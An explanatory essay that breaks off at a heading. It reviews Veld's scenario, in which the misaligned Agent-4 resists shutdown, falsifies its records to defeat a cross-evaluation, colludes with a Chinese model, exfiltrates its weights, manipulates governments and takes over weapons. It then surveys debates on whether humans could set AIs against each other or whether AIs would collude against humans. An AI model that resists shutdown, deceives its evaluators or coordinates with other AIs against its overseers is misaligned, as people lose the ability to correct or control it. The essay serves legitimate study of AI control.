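*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), the scenario in which Agent-4 writes to foreign leaders, gives a far more detailed version. Steven Veld wrote it as a fellow of MATS, a programme that connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment and governance, and the AI Futures Project published it on 11 January 2026. The events are those he thinks most likely. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project helped choose them and consider them at least plausible.

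The scenario is a variation on *AI 2027*, which the same group published in 2025. Veld made two main changes. The leading American company now has close competitors, and Agent-4 resists when the company shuts it down. He also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important. He thinks much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends less on the year than on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research.

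OpenBrain leads the American race, with NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs a month behind, and none of them wants to slow down. By the summer of 2027, OpenBrain spends 3% of its computing power on safety, Elaris 7% and NeuroMorph 9%. OpenBrain continues despite rumours that its current model is only pretending to be aligned. Its next model, Agent-4, has long-term goals that conflict with its makers' and knows that it must work against them. The companies' rivalry has helped to produce a misaligned AI at the company that spent the smallest share on safety, though no AI has exploited that rivalry at this point.

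Competition also gives humanity three attempts at alignment instead of one. Elaris succeeds, with help from NeuroMorph's research, and its model Elara-3 works for the human side for the rest of the story. Most of what later goes well depends on the assumption that Elara-3 is aligned. Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project, and a commenter on the project's blog doubted that Elara-3 would be so well aligned.

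In September, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may soon discover what it is. If it escaped on its own, it would have little computing power, no excuse if caught and no strong allies. So it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. China has stolen from OpenBrain before, so another theft wouldn't cast suspicion on Agent-4. Agent-4 uses the rivalry between the US and China without persuading anybody. The plan depends on OpenBrain letting a model it has reason to distrust help guard the company's secrets.

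The copy goes to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, which gives it to its own model, Deep-1, to study. DeepCent's staff warn Deep-1 about American trickery but are less suspicious of Deep-1 itself, which is also misaligned. Deep-1 evades their monitoring and talks to Agent-4. Each AI expects to end up powerless next to the United States if it acts alone, so they form a joint organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies of both. In the commentary on the scenario, Veld explains that each would like to cooperate while it was useful and then betray the other. They don't betray each other because neither can ever seize power alone.

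Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought Deep-1 was too trusting, and asked why Agent-4, which is much more intelligent and has already deceived its developer, wouldn't take control of the joint organisation. Veld answered that DeepCent's staff trust their own model more than an American one, and that Deep-1 could probably persuade them to shut Agent-4 down. If so, the alliance between the AIs depends on humans who don't know it exists. Veld added that Deep-1 is desperate because the United States has more computing power, and that Agent-4 will help fully or not at all. He conceded that a more gradual merger would probably be more rational, and said he wasn't sure how the game theory would play out.

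### Doubt about the American verdict

In October, a newspaper publishes a leaked memo about Agent-4's misalignment. The American President then tries to use one AI against another by ordering Elara-3 and Agent-4 to evaluate each other. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House decides that "more likely than not" misaligned is bad enough and shuts Agent-4 down.

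In the AI Futures Project's account, Chinese experts study the published results with help from Deep-1, which steers them towards doubt. China's leaders already believe that the United States wants to dominate the world. They find it convenient to think that the Americans shut down an AI that wouldn't serve that ambition, and the idea spreads to other countries. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, partly because Deep-1, now renamed Deep-2, has become nearly as capable. By then Agent-4 has hidden more copies elsewhere.

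The rivalry between the two powers helps Agent-4 in a different way here, by giving people a reason to reject evidence because of who produced it. This works only if the evidence is already ambiguous. Agent-4's tampering makes it ambiguous, and American secrecy adds to the problem, since the White House and a few committees of Congress see the full report while everyone else gets a redacted version. A foreign ministry could reasonably discount a finding it couldn't check.

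A reader on another copy of the AI Futures Project's blog didn't believe the shutdown would happen. The reader thought no American government would destroy such a powerful weapon, and that the government would instead classify Agent-4 and use it for cyberattacks. The United States would then be the first host state, and Agent-4 would have much less need to write letters abroad.

### The appeal to governments and the American reply

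In November, Agent-4 considers getting what it wants either by taking over the world or by making a deal for a share of future resources. It would be better placed to do either if governments ran it in their data centres. The United States and China lose little by refusing because they have strong AIs of their own, so it concentrates on other governments. It publishes its weights for anyone to download, then sends its letter.

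The AI Futures Project describes the letter as moderate in tone. Agent-4 grants that the leaders have good reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust the United States even less, because within a year that country will have an AI nobody can challenge. It says any host will be able to see everything it does and switch it off if it stops serving the national interest. Agent-4 is appealing to two rivalries, one between the leading power and everybody else, and the other among the countries that are behind.

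Agent-4's success depends on whether governments believe they can change their minds later. Each host could switch off its own copies, but the other hosts' copies would keep running. Agent-4 would therefore lose little, while the country that switched its copies off would lose the advantage they gave it and its protection against every other country. The right to switch the AI off is worth much less to a dozen governments acting separately than if they all used it together.

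In the example with two states, the AI's most effective tool was a bonus for a state that accepted alone. Agent-4 can't offer anyone such an exclusive advantage because it publishes its weights, so it relies on each government's fear that others will accept.

The United States threatens sanctions that include the expulsion of diplomats and wide trade restrictions. It offers to share 15% of its AI computing power and access to the strongest version of Elara-3. The offer comes with mutual inspections, so the United States also opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors. Its closest allies, such as Japan, Germany and France, also get seats on the committee that oversees American AI, but they can vote only on certain major decisions, including any that might give the United States a decisive advantage in a global conflict.

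The allies and a number of other countries accept quickly. The governments that refuse, including Iran and Pakistan, begin by using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. They object that the American offer would leave them dependent on the United States, whereas they can run Agent-4 themselves. Veld gives them some grounds for this, because the offer doesn't guarantee access to later and better models. The key assumption is that these governments mind depending on Washington more than they mind depending on Agent-4. That is easy to believe of Iran, but less so of India or Brazil, which both have a great deal of trade to lose.

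Inspections are another weak point. They work only if inspectors can recognise Agent-4 by a digital fingerprint that the AI can't disguise. Veld calls this highly uncertain. Without such a fingerprint, a government could accept the American computing power and secretly run Agent-4 as well.

### From small tasks to weapons

Desperate governments hand over more power, so Agent-4 secretly helps criminal groups, and some governments then use Agent-4 to fight the crime. Together with Deep-2, it spreads hostile stories about the United States through chatbots and disguised accounts. Host states use Agent-4 for cyberattacks on American AI projects, and the United States retaliates. As war begins to look likely, many governments let Agent-4 aim their drones and missiles. Where they don't, it breaks into their military software.

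All these quarrels already existed between the United States and countries that expect it to overwhelm them. The scenario depends on them escalating extremely fast. Agent-4 publishes its weights on 5 November, and on 4 December Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. In those 29 days, governments that had planned to try Agent-4 on unimportant work let it into their weapons systems. Armed forces normally take years to adopt new equipment. Fear of an imminent war would speed them up, but it might also make officers warier of an AI that their main adversary had declared misaligned and that their neighbours were also running.

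In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Veld chose this figure without calculating it, but it shows how far someone sympathetic to the argument thinks that division would take an AI. Agent-4 still expects to lose a war, even with superhuman hacking skills, a partner inside China's leading AI company and more than a dozen host states.

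The AIs don't wait for better odds because American computing power will soon make Elara-3 far stronger than they are. One reader thought rival countries could slow American progress considerably by attacking power supplies and staff as well as computers. Veld mentioned on the AI Futures Project's blog that, in a more technical draft, he had estimated that cyberattacks would slow it by only about 10%. If the reader is right, Agent-4 would have more time to gather allies and less reason to gamble.

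After the Iranian strike, Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are inclined to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them to take the threats seriously, since the AIs behind them don't fear retaliation as humans do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone industry and stops there, and the world war the AIs hoped for doesn't happen. The outcome depends on one piece of good advice from an AI that the Americans had good reason to trust. In the version that Shulman described to Patel, every AI in the world is secretly working for the takeover, so no government could get such advice.

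### The settlement

Agent-4 and Deep-2 now contact Elara-3 and propose to divide the universe. They care little about Earth. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any of Agent-4's hosts.

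These terms are very generous to the AIs. If they care only about how much of space they can expect to control, a 10% chance of taking everything is worth a tenth of space to them. They should therefore accept any guaranteed share above a tenth, but they get three quarters. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 is averse to the deaths a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, would rather keep a small share than risk losing everything. The AIs are more willing to gamble because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing. The division therefore depends more on how much each side fears a war than on how likely each is to win it. A more reckless American government might have held out for most of the universe.

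A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that, to extract this deal, the AIs must prove that they have the weapons they have been hiding. Veld replied that the AIs would attack immediately if the talks failed, so the other side would have no time to use what it had learned. But Elara-3 would then have to believe that the AIs would attack despite poor odds, rather than withdraw and wait.

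To hold each other to the agreement, the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms control treaty among the humans and, secretly, the division of space. Until the world has enough chips that can run only Consensus-1, governments shut down roughly 90% of their AI computing power. In an earlier response to *AI 2027*, which includes a similar pact, Gatlen doubted that two misaligned AIs could build a common successor. Gatlen argued that the weaker AI can't check whether the stronger one is deceiving it, that combining their goals in a single system may be extremely hard, and that no stronger party exists to enforce the contract. Gatlen gave about 90% odds, by intuition, that an advanced AI would need more than a year to extract its own values accurately and transplant them, whereas Consensus-1 is running within months.

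Gatlen's argument about the used car applies equally to Agent-4's human hosts, who are much less capable than the AI whose promises they are judging. The scenario ends badly for many of them. Agent-4 and Deep-2 disclose the treaty to the governments that trust them, but not the division of space. After the AIs leave for the stars, the United States and Elara-3 overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes.

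Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, so American officials know that Deep-2 has bargained for itself without China's knowledge. They keep the negotiation secret and don't warn China. The last and largest deception in the story works because these officials would rather make a deal with the AIs than talk honestly with China.

### What the authors and their readers doubt

Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, wrote in a comment published with the scenario that the sequence of upheaval followed by a grand treaty felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" to him. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. He still takes the scenario seriously because similar things often happen in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, in which people play out such crises. The exercises are weak evidence, since players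 with an afternoon to get through a crisis may strike dramatic deals more readily than governments do.

Veld also thinks it plausible that the settlement would collapse, and that the AIs would then attempt a takeover, followed by a world war. He can't say which outcome is more likely, and chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to model. He tried two other endings but ran into problems with both, and settled on one much like a version of *AI 2027*. He isn't sure whether the similarity reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination.

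One reader argued on the AI Futures Project's blog that Veld exaggerates how willingly governments would give up their negotiating power, which would make Agent-4's task harder than the scenario suggests. Another expected the public and politicians to pay no attention until it was too late, which would make it easier. Veld agreed that this was plausible, but noted that the most drastic American measures in his story come from the executive branch, where defence and intelligence officials tend to notice such dangers before Congress does. An error in either direction would change the AIs' 10% chance, but the scenario provides no way to tell by how much.

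### Persuasion, offers and shared information

The argument is easier to assess one step at a time because some steps require much less of the AI than others. The table gives a judgement of what each step in Veld's scenario depends on and what would change if governments shared what they knew with each other.

| Step | What the AI mainly needs | Effect of shared information |
|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-4 | A role in OpenBrain's security | Small, because China wants the weights |
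| Governments doubt the American verdict | Persuasion, with a receptive audience | Large, if foreign experts can check the full evidence |
| Governments agree to host Agent-4 | An attractive offer | Moderate, because some would want it anyway |
| Police use Agent-4 against crime it has encouraged | Concealment | Large, because investigators could compare cases |
| Armed forces let Agent-4 aim weapons | Fear of war, and hacking | Moderate, because hosts could compare its advice |
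| Governments sign a treaty with a hidden purpose | Superhuman persuasion | Decisive, if the White House tells the others |

Only the treaty clearly requires superhuman persuasion. When a reader asked why suspicious governments would sign, Veld replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that the governments had no good alternative, and that several superhumanly persuasive AIs were all urging them to sign. Raising doubts about the American verdict takes less skill, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell governments what they already partly believe. A competent human propagandist might manage that, though probably not in dozens of countries at once.

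The appeal to governments needs the least persuasion. If Agent-4 really can help a country catch up, a plain letter with instructions might be enough, and officials could confirm the benefits for themselves. This part of the story is closest to Shulman's bargain, and better information would do the least to prevent it. A government that knew exactly how dangerous Agent-4 was might still accept if it thought its position was otherwise hopeless. Like the weaker state in the earlier example, it could honestly tell its neighbours that it was going to accept.

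Hosting alone doesn't give Agent-4 much power. To get from small tasks to missiles, it has to keep its hosts afraid while hiding its part in causing the fear, which leaves it vulnerable to exposure. India and Pakistan both run Agent-4 in the scenario. If both let it aim their missiles, each would depend on an AI that was also advising its enemy, and neither would gain an edge over the other. If two intelligence services shared what it had told them, they might find that it had given each a different account of the same border incident. Agent-4 could tell every host the same story, but then it would have a harder time turning them against each other. Rival intelligence services rarely show each other their files, though, and Agent-4's best protection may be that doing so would reveal how much each relied on it.

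The AI Futures Project has since recommended steps that would remove some of Agent-4's opportunities. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it called in July for a slowdown that the United States and China could both verify, with superintelligence delayed until 2040. Kokotajlo would also have AI companies disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Foreign experts who had followed Agent-4's development from the start could have judged the American verdict for themselves, and it would have been much harder to convince people that Washington had invented the danger. Disclosure would do less about the countries that had fallen behind, which would still have no comparable AI of their own unless the leading powers gave them a dependable share in one.

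## The view that humans can set AIs against each other

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would each like to betray the other but never find a good moment. People who want to set AIs against each other hope humans could create that moment. If humans could do this reliably, they might get useful work out of very capable AIs without trusting any of them.

*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, includes the hope of "AI checks and balances". People would use some AIs to criticise, supervise and even rewrite others, and the arrangement might be safe even if no single AI was. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post, discusses a version from the Foresight Institute, which expects a variety of AIs to restrain each other as the branches of government do under the US constitution. The post points out that the constitution works only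 because politicians have a limited ability to collude.

### Why AIs might fail to unite

An AI's goals can differ from what its developers intended in many ways, so two misaligned AIs from different developers probably have different goals. Neither has an obvious reason to want the other to succeed, and they may not know what the other wants. Redwood Research, writing about deals with misaligned AIs, expects many of them to care mainly about themselves or to be unsure what they would value on reflection, which would make them less sure that other AIs share their goals. A reader replied that an AI could be unsure of its own values and still expect misaligned AIs to end up wanting similar things.

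The people who run the AIs' computers also decide which AIs work together, what each one knows and what offers it receives. Like the ruler in Acemoglu's model, they can make offers early and give each AI different terms.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Drexler was answering people who assumed that several superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, would inevitably collude and so act as one.

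Drexler thinks AIs can collude most easily when there are few of them and they have similar histories and goals, talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. Collusion is also easier if the plot can survive a few defectors. It becomes much harder if there are many AIs with different goals, if they can exchange little information, if each makes only a single decision, and if one defector can ruin the plot.

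Developers have ordinary reasons to create these obstacles. Competing AIs produce better proposals, and independent critics find more mistakes. A model that treats each problem separately gives more stable results than one whose answers depend on what it did before. An AI would have trouble taking part in a long conspiracy if it checked a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, checked whether a building is stable, with no memory of the patient.

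But customers may prefer AIs that spend weeks on a project alongside other AIs. Such AIs have memory, open communication channels and repeated dealings with each other, all of which help collusion. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* warns that it would be reckless to treat limited, specialised AIs as the default, and doubts that a typical software developer would pay for Drexler's precautions unless many people were already worried about collusion. It gives his ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with the help of superintelligent advice.

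Drexler claims only that some arrangements of superintelligent AIs would resist collusion, so describing one that fails does not refute him. A reader objected that this standard was unhelpful because developers have to decide which approaches are promising, and thought copies of the same model were fairly likely to collude. Drexler agreed that copies need special care and said they should count as a single source of information for some purposes. He was still defending the general approach in January 2025, when his newsletter *AI Prospects* published the essay "AI Safety Without Trusting AI".

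Another reader questioned whether larger numbers make collusion harder. Dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup in a large circle. Drexler replied that defectors also make large conspiracies harder. Both can be right, because each extra member is another possible informer if a plot needs everyone to keep a secret, but another possible recruit if it needs only a certain number of supporters. Humans who want to divide AIs therefore need both a large number of them and the ability to stop a plot as soon as one AI reports it.

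### A coalition around human interests

A more hopeful version of the argument assumes that some AIs are partly aligned. AIs that each care somewhat about humans would have that concern in common, so they could form a more natural coalition than misaligned AIs with unrelated goals, which might then unite only out of necessity. A participant in the debate with Drexler compared this to the Second World War, in which the democracies had more in common than Germany and Japan did.

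His example had one AI that wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another that wants to preserve humans and increase that capacity. The obvious compromise is to preserve humans and leave their capacity for pleasure unchanged. The two AIs' mistakes would cancel out, and humans would do better than under either AI alone.

This works only if the AIs' mistakes differ. Suppose 100 AIs each have values that are off by some typical amount, and the group acts on the average of those values. If the errors are independent, the average is off by about a tenth of that amount. If the correlation between any two AIs' errors is 0.5, the average is off by about 71% of that amount, and adding more AIs hardly helps. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* calls it wildly optimistic to expect mostly uncorrelated mistakes, and somewhat optimistic to expect the AIs to have equal bargaining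 power.

The war is also an awkward precedent because, as another participant objected, the Soviet Union did much to defeat Germany and was not a democracy. It had also cooperated with Germany before joining the Allies, so common values don't explain who fought on which side. In another reply, a participant still pictured the AIs killing everyone and dividing the universe even if they were partially aligned, and expected to like only a little of what they built.

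### The same game with the roles reversed

If no AI cares about humans, the plan has to rely on rewards and punishments. The earlier example with two states then applies with only the labels changed.

| | An AI divides two states | Humans divide two AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Holding together | Both refuse to run the AI | Both keep quiet about a plot to take over |
| Defecting | Running the AI | Reporting the plot |
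| The divider's offer | Weapons and economic help | Money, computing power or legal protection |
| Effect of cutting communication | Each state suspects that the other has accepted | Each AI suspects that the other has reported |
| Reason to doubt the offer | The AI may turn on its host | Humans may not pay an AI they consider dangerous |
| Defence against the divider | Sanctions on a state that accepts | A way to punish informers |

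The payoffs can stay the same. Each AI gets 10 if the plot succeeds. If only one reports, it gets 6 and the other gets 0 because humans shut it down. If both report, each gets 2. The thresholds therefore stay the same. An AI keeps quiet if it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to keep quiet, or at least two-thirds likely if humans offer a bonus of 3 to an AI that reports alone. If the bonus is above 4, both AIs report, and neither gets the bonus because neither reported alone.

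Having more AIs in the plot helps the humans. Suppose there are 20 AIs and one informer can stop the plot. To keep quiet, each AI must believe there is at least a one-third chance that all 19 others will too. If they decide independently, each must be about 94% likely to keep quiet. With a bonus of 3, each must be about 98% likely.

In Cason and Mui's experiment, leaders who robbed both players usually met joint resistance, and leaders did better by favouring one player. A developer that intended to delete all its AIs regardless of how they behaved would likewise give them a common interest in resisting, so it would do better to treat informers visibly well.

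All these calculations assume that each AI is uncertain about what the others will do and judges its own choice separately from theirs. Many of the objections are that this would not be true of superintelligent AIs.

### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

Yudkowsky (2022) rejects the plan in points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he imagines humanity alongside 20 superintelligences with different goals. He thinks the natural outcome is that the 20 cooperate with each other but not with humans, who can't join the agreement because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

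In point 35, Yudkowsky imagines humans using one AI to check another's work. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. Even if the designer doesn't know the checker's goal, it can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its design through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer, it has a good reason to approve the design. Yudkowsky says human-level AIs couldn't verify it this way. In a version that needs less theory, the design contains a new superintelligence that the checker can see will divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

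Two AIs that each want the whole universe can still gain by cooperating against humans, because their goals can differ without being opposite. Suppose each AI values owning the universe at 1, and values it at 0 if the other AI owns it or if humans shut both AIs down. If they remove the humans and toss a coin for the universe, each can expect 0.5, which is better than being shut down. If each AI instead hated the other's victory as much as it would enjoy its own, the other's victory would be worth −1, and the coin toss would average 0, no better than being shut down. In the debate with Drexler, Yudkowsky argued that humans would need this kind of exact opposition to turn AIs against each other, and that current training methods are far too crude to produce it.

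The person who had proposed the coalition of partly aligned AIs replied that an AI could just as well ally with humans. That is true in this example, since an AI that helped humans shut down its rival in return for half the universe would also get 0.5. The AIs' different goals explain why they might cooperate with each other, but not why humans must be left out. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the claim that superintelligences can verify each other's commitments but humans can't verify a superintelligence's commitments.

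In a podcast with the economist James Miller, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that people who unite to seize others' resources have to worry about betrayal once they succeed, as happened in the French Revolution. AIs that can't understand each other's inner workings could face the same problem. Miller thinks the worst case might be that powerful AIs can understand each other this way while humans still can't. If humans learned to do it first, they could judge much better which AI was keeping its word.

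Yudkowsky accepted that people might get relatively weak AIs not to cooperate. He wanted to know what those AIs could accomplish before somebody built stronger ones six months later. Drexler replied that they could help with engineering, planning and testing defences, so that the world would be hard to attack by the time stronger AIs arrived. The two therefore disagree less about today's AIs than about how much humans could do with them in the time available. Yudkowsky also thought it dangerous to make AIs spy on each other, because they would have to think about deception and other minds. He would rather build one AI that didn't think about either.

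### Agreement without a conversation

Thane Ruthenis's essay, which made the common-sense case for AIs allying against humans, also explains how AIs might reach an agreement without talking. It compares them to two criminals whom the police question separately. If the criminals know each other well enough, each can guess which alibi the other will choose, and their stories match. They don't know a third criminal well enough to predict his alibi, so his story differs and he looks like a liar, even though they mean him no harm.

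Ruthenis thinks superintelligences would be like the two friends, because reasoners make fewer mistakes as they improve and so arrive at the same answers more often. A superintelligence deciding whether to join a plot would know that the others were working through the same problem by nearly the same methods. It could conclude that they would make the same choice it did, whether that was to cooperate or to betray the others.

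This could stop a reward for informers from working. In the earlier example with two AIs, a sole informer gets a bonus of 5. Suppose each AI thinks there is a chance c that the other will reason its way to the same choice, and otherwise considers the other equally likely to report or keep quiet. Keeping quiet is then worth 5 + 5c on average, and reporting is worth 6.5 − 4.5c, so the AI should keep quiet if c is above about 16%. If their choices were not linked in this way, it should always report. A bonus of 10 raises the required chance to one-third. If the AIs are certain to choose alike, there will never be a sole informer, so no bonus for one can work.

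In this calculation, an AI treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should reason this way, and an AI that considered only what its choice would cause would still report. Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. Two excellent chess players may analyse a position in the same way but want different results. To conclude that the other will choose as it does, each AI would need to know a lot about the other's goals and situation as well as its methods.

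This argument depends mostly on the AIs having similar minds, and superintelligence is only one way to get them. Two copies of a fairly ordinary model could each reasonably expect the other to do the same thing. Different offers might weaken that expectation, since the copies would no longer face the same decision. Unequal offers were also the more dependable way to divide a group in the earlier models.

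Ruthenis also considers superintelligences that inspect each other's code. Each works out how to state its own goals precisely, and together they build a successor whose goals are a weighted combination of theirs and give it all their resources. Humans who haven't solved alignment can't state their own goals this way, and they can't tell whether the successor would respect those goals. The AIs could help with both problems, but they would then have to share the universe with one more party.

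Gatlen's doubts about a common successor apply here. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* adds that an AI's values probably won't fit neatly into a formula, and that an AI could deceive the others about what code it is running. It describes this much cooperation as pretty unlikely at roughly human-level intelligence, because evolution strongly selected humans for the ability to understand each other, whereas developers will probably give that skill less weight in AIs. This is the most demanding of the arguments because the AIs must be superintelligent, have access to each other's code and have a solution to alignment, although they don't need similar minds.

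### The tribe and the two colonial powers

Ruthenis finds these arguments plausible but doesn't think they are necessary. He argues that powerful parties often exploit weaker ones together, even when they hate each other, because they can talk to each other faster and more often than to the weak. His example is oligarchs who fear one another but still exploit the rest of the country together.

His story is about a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. The tribesman knows where to find the resources they want. He meets both sides, leaks some of what each tells him to the other, and then chooses one. He offers to lead the rival nation into a trap, or to cheat it out of its gains, if his chosen ally will protect the tribe and share its prosperity with them.

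The offer is sensible, and the chosen nation considers it seriously. But before its envoys see the tribesman again, they meet their rivals many times to argue over territory and perhaps a trade treaty. In one argument, the envoys score a point by hinting that the tribe dislikes their rivals. The rivals grow a little more suspicious, which makes the trap a little less likely to work and the tribesman's offer less valuable. After a few more such hints, both nations understand his plan. The rivals make a better counteroffer than anything he could have offered, and the two nations settle their business at the tribe's expense.

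The tribe loses because other people keep renegotiating while it waits for its next meeting, even if neither nation is loyal to the other. The story doesn't require superintelligence or similar minds, so it could apply to much weaker AIs than Yudkowsky's arguments do. But the AIs must be able to bargain with each other often and with little interference, and they need something to offer that humans can't match.

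A critic of the essay replied that colonial powers fought each other constantly and that different tribes took different sides. He thought the choice of ally mattered, and that the Cherokee did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis agreed that the powers competed, but asked how often colonised people ended up better off for playing them against each other. The history suggests that a weak group can win better terms or more time by dividing stronger parties, but that this doesn't make it secure.

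*Cooperation with and between AGIs* gives a less violent example. Kindergarten children who want more cookies could in principle organise and negotiate. But their teachers can coordinate better and draw on a century of experience with children, while the children will leave kindergarten within a year. Cats do well with individual humans, who feed them and pay for their medical care, but have no influence over the agreement among humans to spay them. Similarly, an AI might be considerate to the people it worked with while its agreements with other AIs disregarded humans altogether.

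Frequent contact doesn't always lead to conspiracy. When Yudkowsky told the technology executive Adam D'Angelo that superintelligences would form a coalition without humans, D'Angelo replied that one could argue something similar about lawyers. Opposing lawyers may meet in court for years, while most of their clients appear only once, yet defence lawyers don't normally betray their clients, partly because other lawyers and judges can recognise and punish betrayal. Humans would need a comparable way to judge AIs that understood their work much better than any human did.

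Humans also have an advantage that the tribe lacked. The colonial envoys didn't depend on the tribe to carry their letters, whereas developers can often decide which AIs communicate and how often. The argument is much weaker while developers keep that control, and gets stronger as they give it up for speed or convenience.

### Children with a treasure chest

In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make another comparison, to a few children who officially govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths are initially split into hostile factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to last only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

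This objection is about power, so it would hold even if the sociopaths communicated badly and had nothing in common. A reward is useful only if the informer can't get it more easily by force. In the earlier example, the AIs' payoff of 6 for reporting alone depends on humans still being able to give or withhold it. So the plan has to start while humans are in control, and it can't by itself keep them in control indefinitely.

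Yudkowsky and Soares see a further problem if humans use the AIs to solve alignment. Once humans have an aligned superintelligence, the other AIs will never get another chance to take the universe for themselves, and those that helped will get only a pittance. The AIs will therefore search especially hard for a way to work together just before the alignment work is complete. They might find one, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, separately trained models can already send each other secret messages.

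The last moment could also strain the AIs' alliance. If they had kept quiet because they expected to deal with each other again, they would lose that reason once they had no future dealings to protect. The value of what humans had promised them would then matter a great deal.

The resources also discuss what humans would do after catching an AI cheating. Humans can use an informer's report to identify which AI to shut down, but they would still need a trustworthy replacement. The report would be far more useful if developers stopped to find out what had gone wrong than if they trained another model by the same method.

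### Why not side with humans?

A 2025 exchange tested the plan more directly. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputed the ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity, in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He thought humans could make the world much harder to attack, partly by leaving physical security to local authorities that didn't all depend on one AI. Kokotajlo reposted the essay with his own comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), and others joined the discussion.

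One commenter, Lukas Finnveden, who has written about offering deals to AIs, thought a government might well buy military AI from several companies, so that different units ran different systems. But even AIs with entirely separate histories might all turn out misaligned, and might then collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Abram Demski, another commenter, doubted that their histories would be so separate. He argued that even thousands of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

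Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who studies AI-enabled coups, asked Finnveden why the AIs would collude with each other rather than with some human group. A single AI faction that sided with humans could report all the others, and humans could openly offer it a deal.

Finnveden favoured such offers but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were far smarter than humans, widely used and hungry for resources. The AIs could probably find some way to communicate. He also doubted that humans would credibly offer them a large share of all future resources. And once the AIs were capable enough, humans probably couldn't judge which faction was telling the truth.

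Davidson replied that the AIs would at best communicate with each other as well as they did with humans, which gave them no advantage. He thought humans might even be the better partners. Humans have legal institutions they are committed to upholding, while an AI that recruits others for a takeover is planning to lie and break the law, which makes its promises less believable. He compared this to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they have destroyed the rule of law. He was unsure, partly because superintelligent AIs might invent ways to make binding commitments that humans didn't know about or wouldn't use.

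Finnveden answered that the AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises, because they could try to arrange the takeover so that each still had some bargaining power afterwards. He thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make large offers even if such offers would work, since he expected people to neglect many useful precautions. AIs might also miss good deals at first, but developers would keep making them smarter until they no longer did. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make such deals and that humans might not be.

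How much humans would have to offer depends on the number of plotters. Suppose 20 AIs have a 50% chance of taking everything. However they plan to divide it, at least one of them will get no more than a twentieth. If that AI values resources in proportion to their amount, its place in the plot is worth at most 2.5% of everything, so it should accept a guaranteed 3% to report the others. With two plotters, the limit rises from 2.5% to 25%. Humans would also have to offer much more to an AI that doubts they will keep their promise. If the AI in the group of 20 thinks there is only a 10% chance that they will, they would have to promise it more than 25%.

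An AI whose desire for resources falls off quickly as it gets more could accept a much smaller offer. Davidson pointed out that such an AI wouldn't need a large share of the universe, and that a few people could make it an offer without getting all of humanity to agree. Finnveden thought a large bitcoin wallet might be enough. If an AI wanted more, a few people would struggle to provide anything secure without a government's support. They couldn't easily give it weapons to defend itself, or legal rights that later governments wouldn't take away.

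Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter called GideonF imagined three misaligned AIs and suggested that humans could offer one of them 80% of the reachable universe to defeat the others. Just over a third might be enough, even if the AIs' own plot was certain to succeed. Ruthenis replied that no such deal could be genuine, because humans couldn't enforce it. The AI would betray them once it no longer needed them, and any tools it gave them to check its honesty would be faulty. His objection is strong when the AI has to fight for humans and then keep to an agreement for ever, but weaker when it only has to hand over evidence that humans can check for themselves before giving anything in return.

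Davidson thought some evidence might be simple, such as proof that another AI had tried to copy its own weights out of the company. Finnveden was less hopeful, because humans might have no way to check the important facts. Davidson suggested that AIs afraid of informers might then consider only plots too complicated for another AI to explain to humans, which would leave them fewer options. Offering a reward for informing could therefore protect humans even if no AI claimed it. But humans would have trouble telling whether the AIs were silent because the offer had deterred them or because they had found a plot that no informer could explain.

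## The view that humans and AIs would form mixed coalitions

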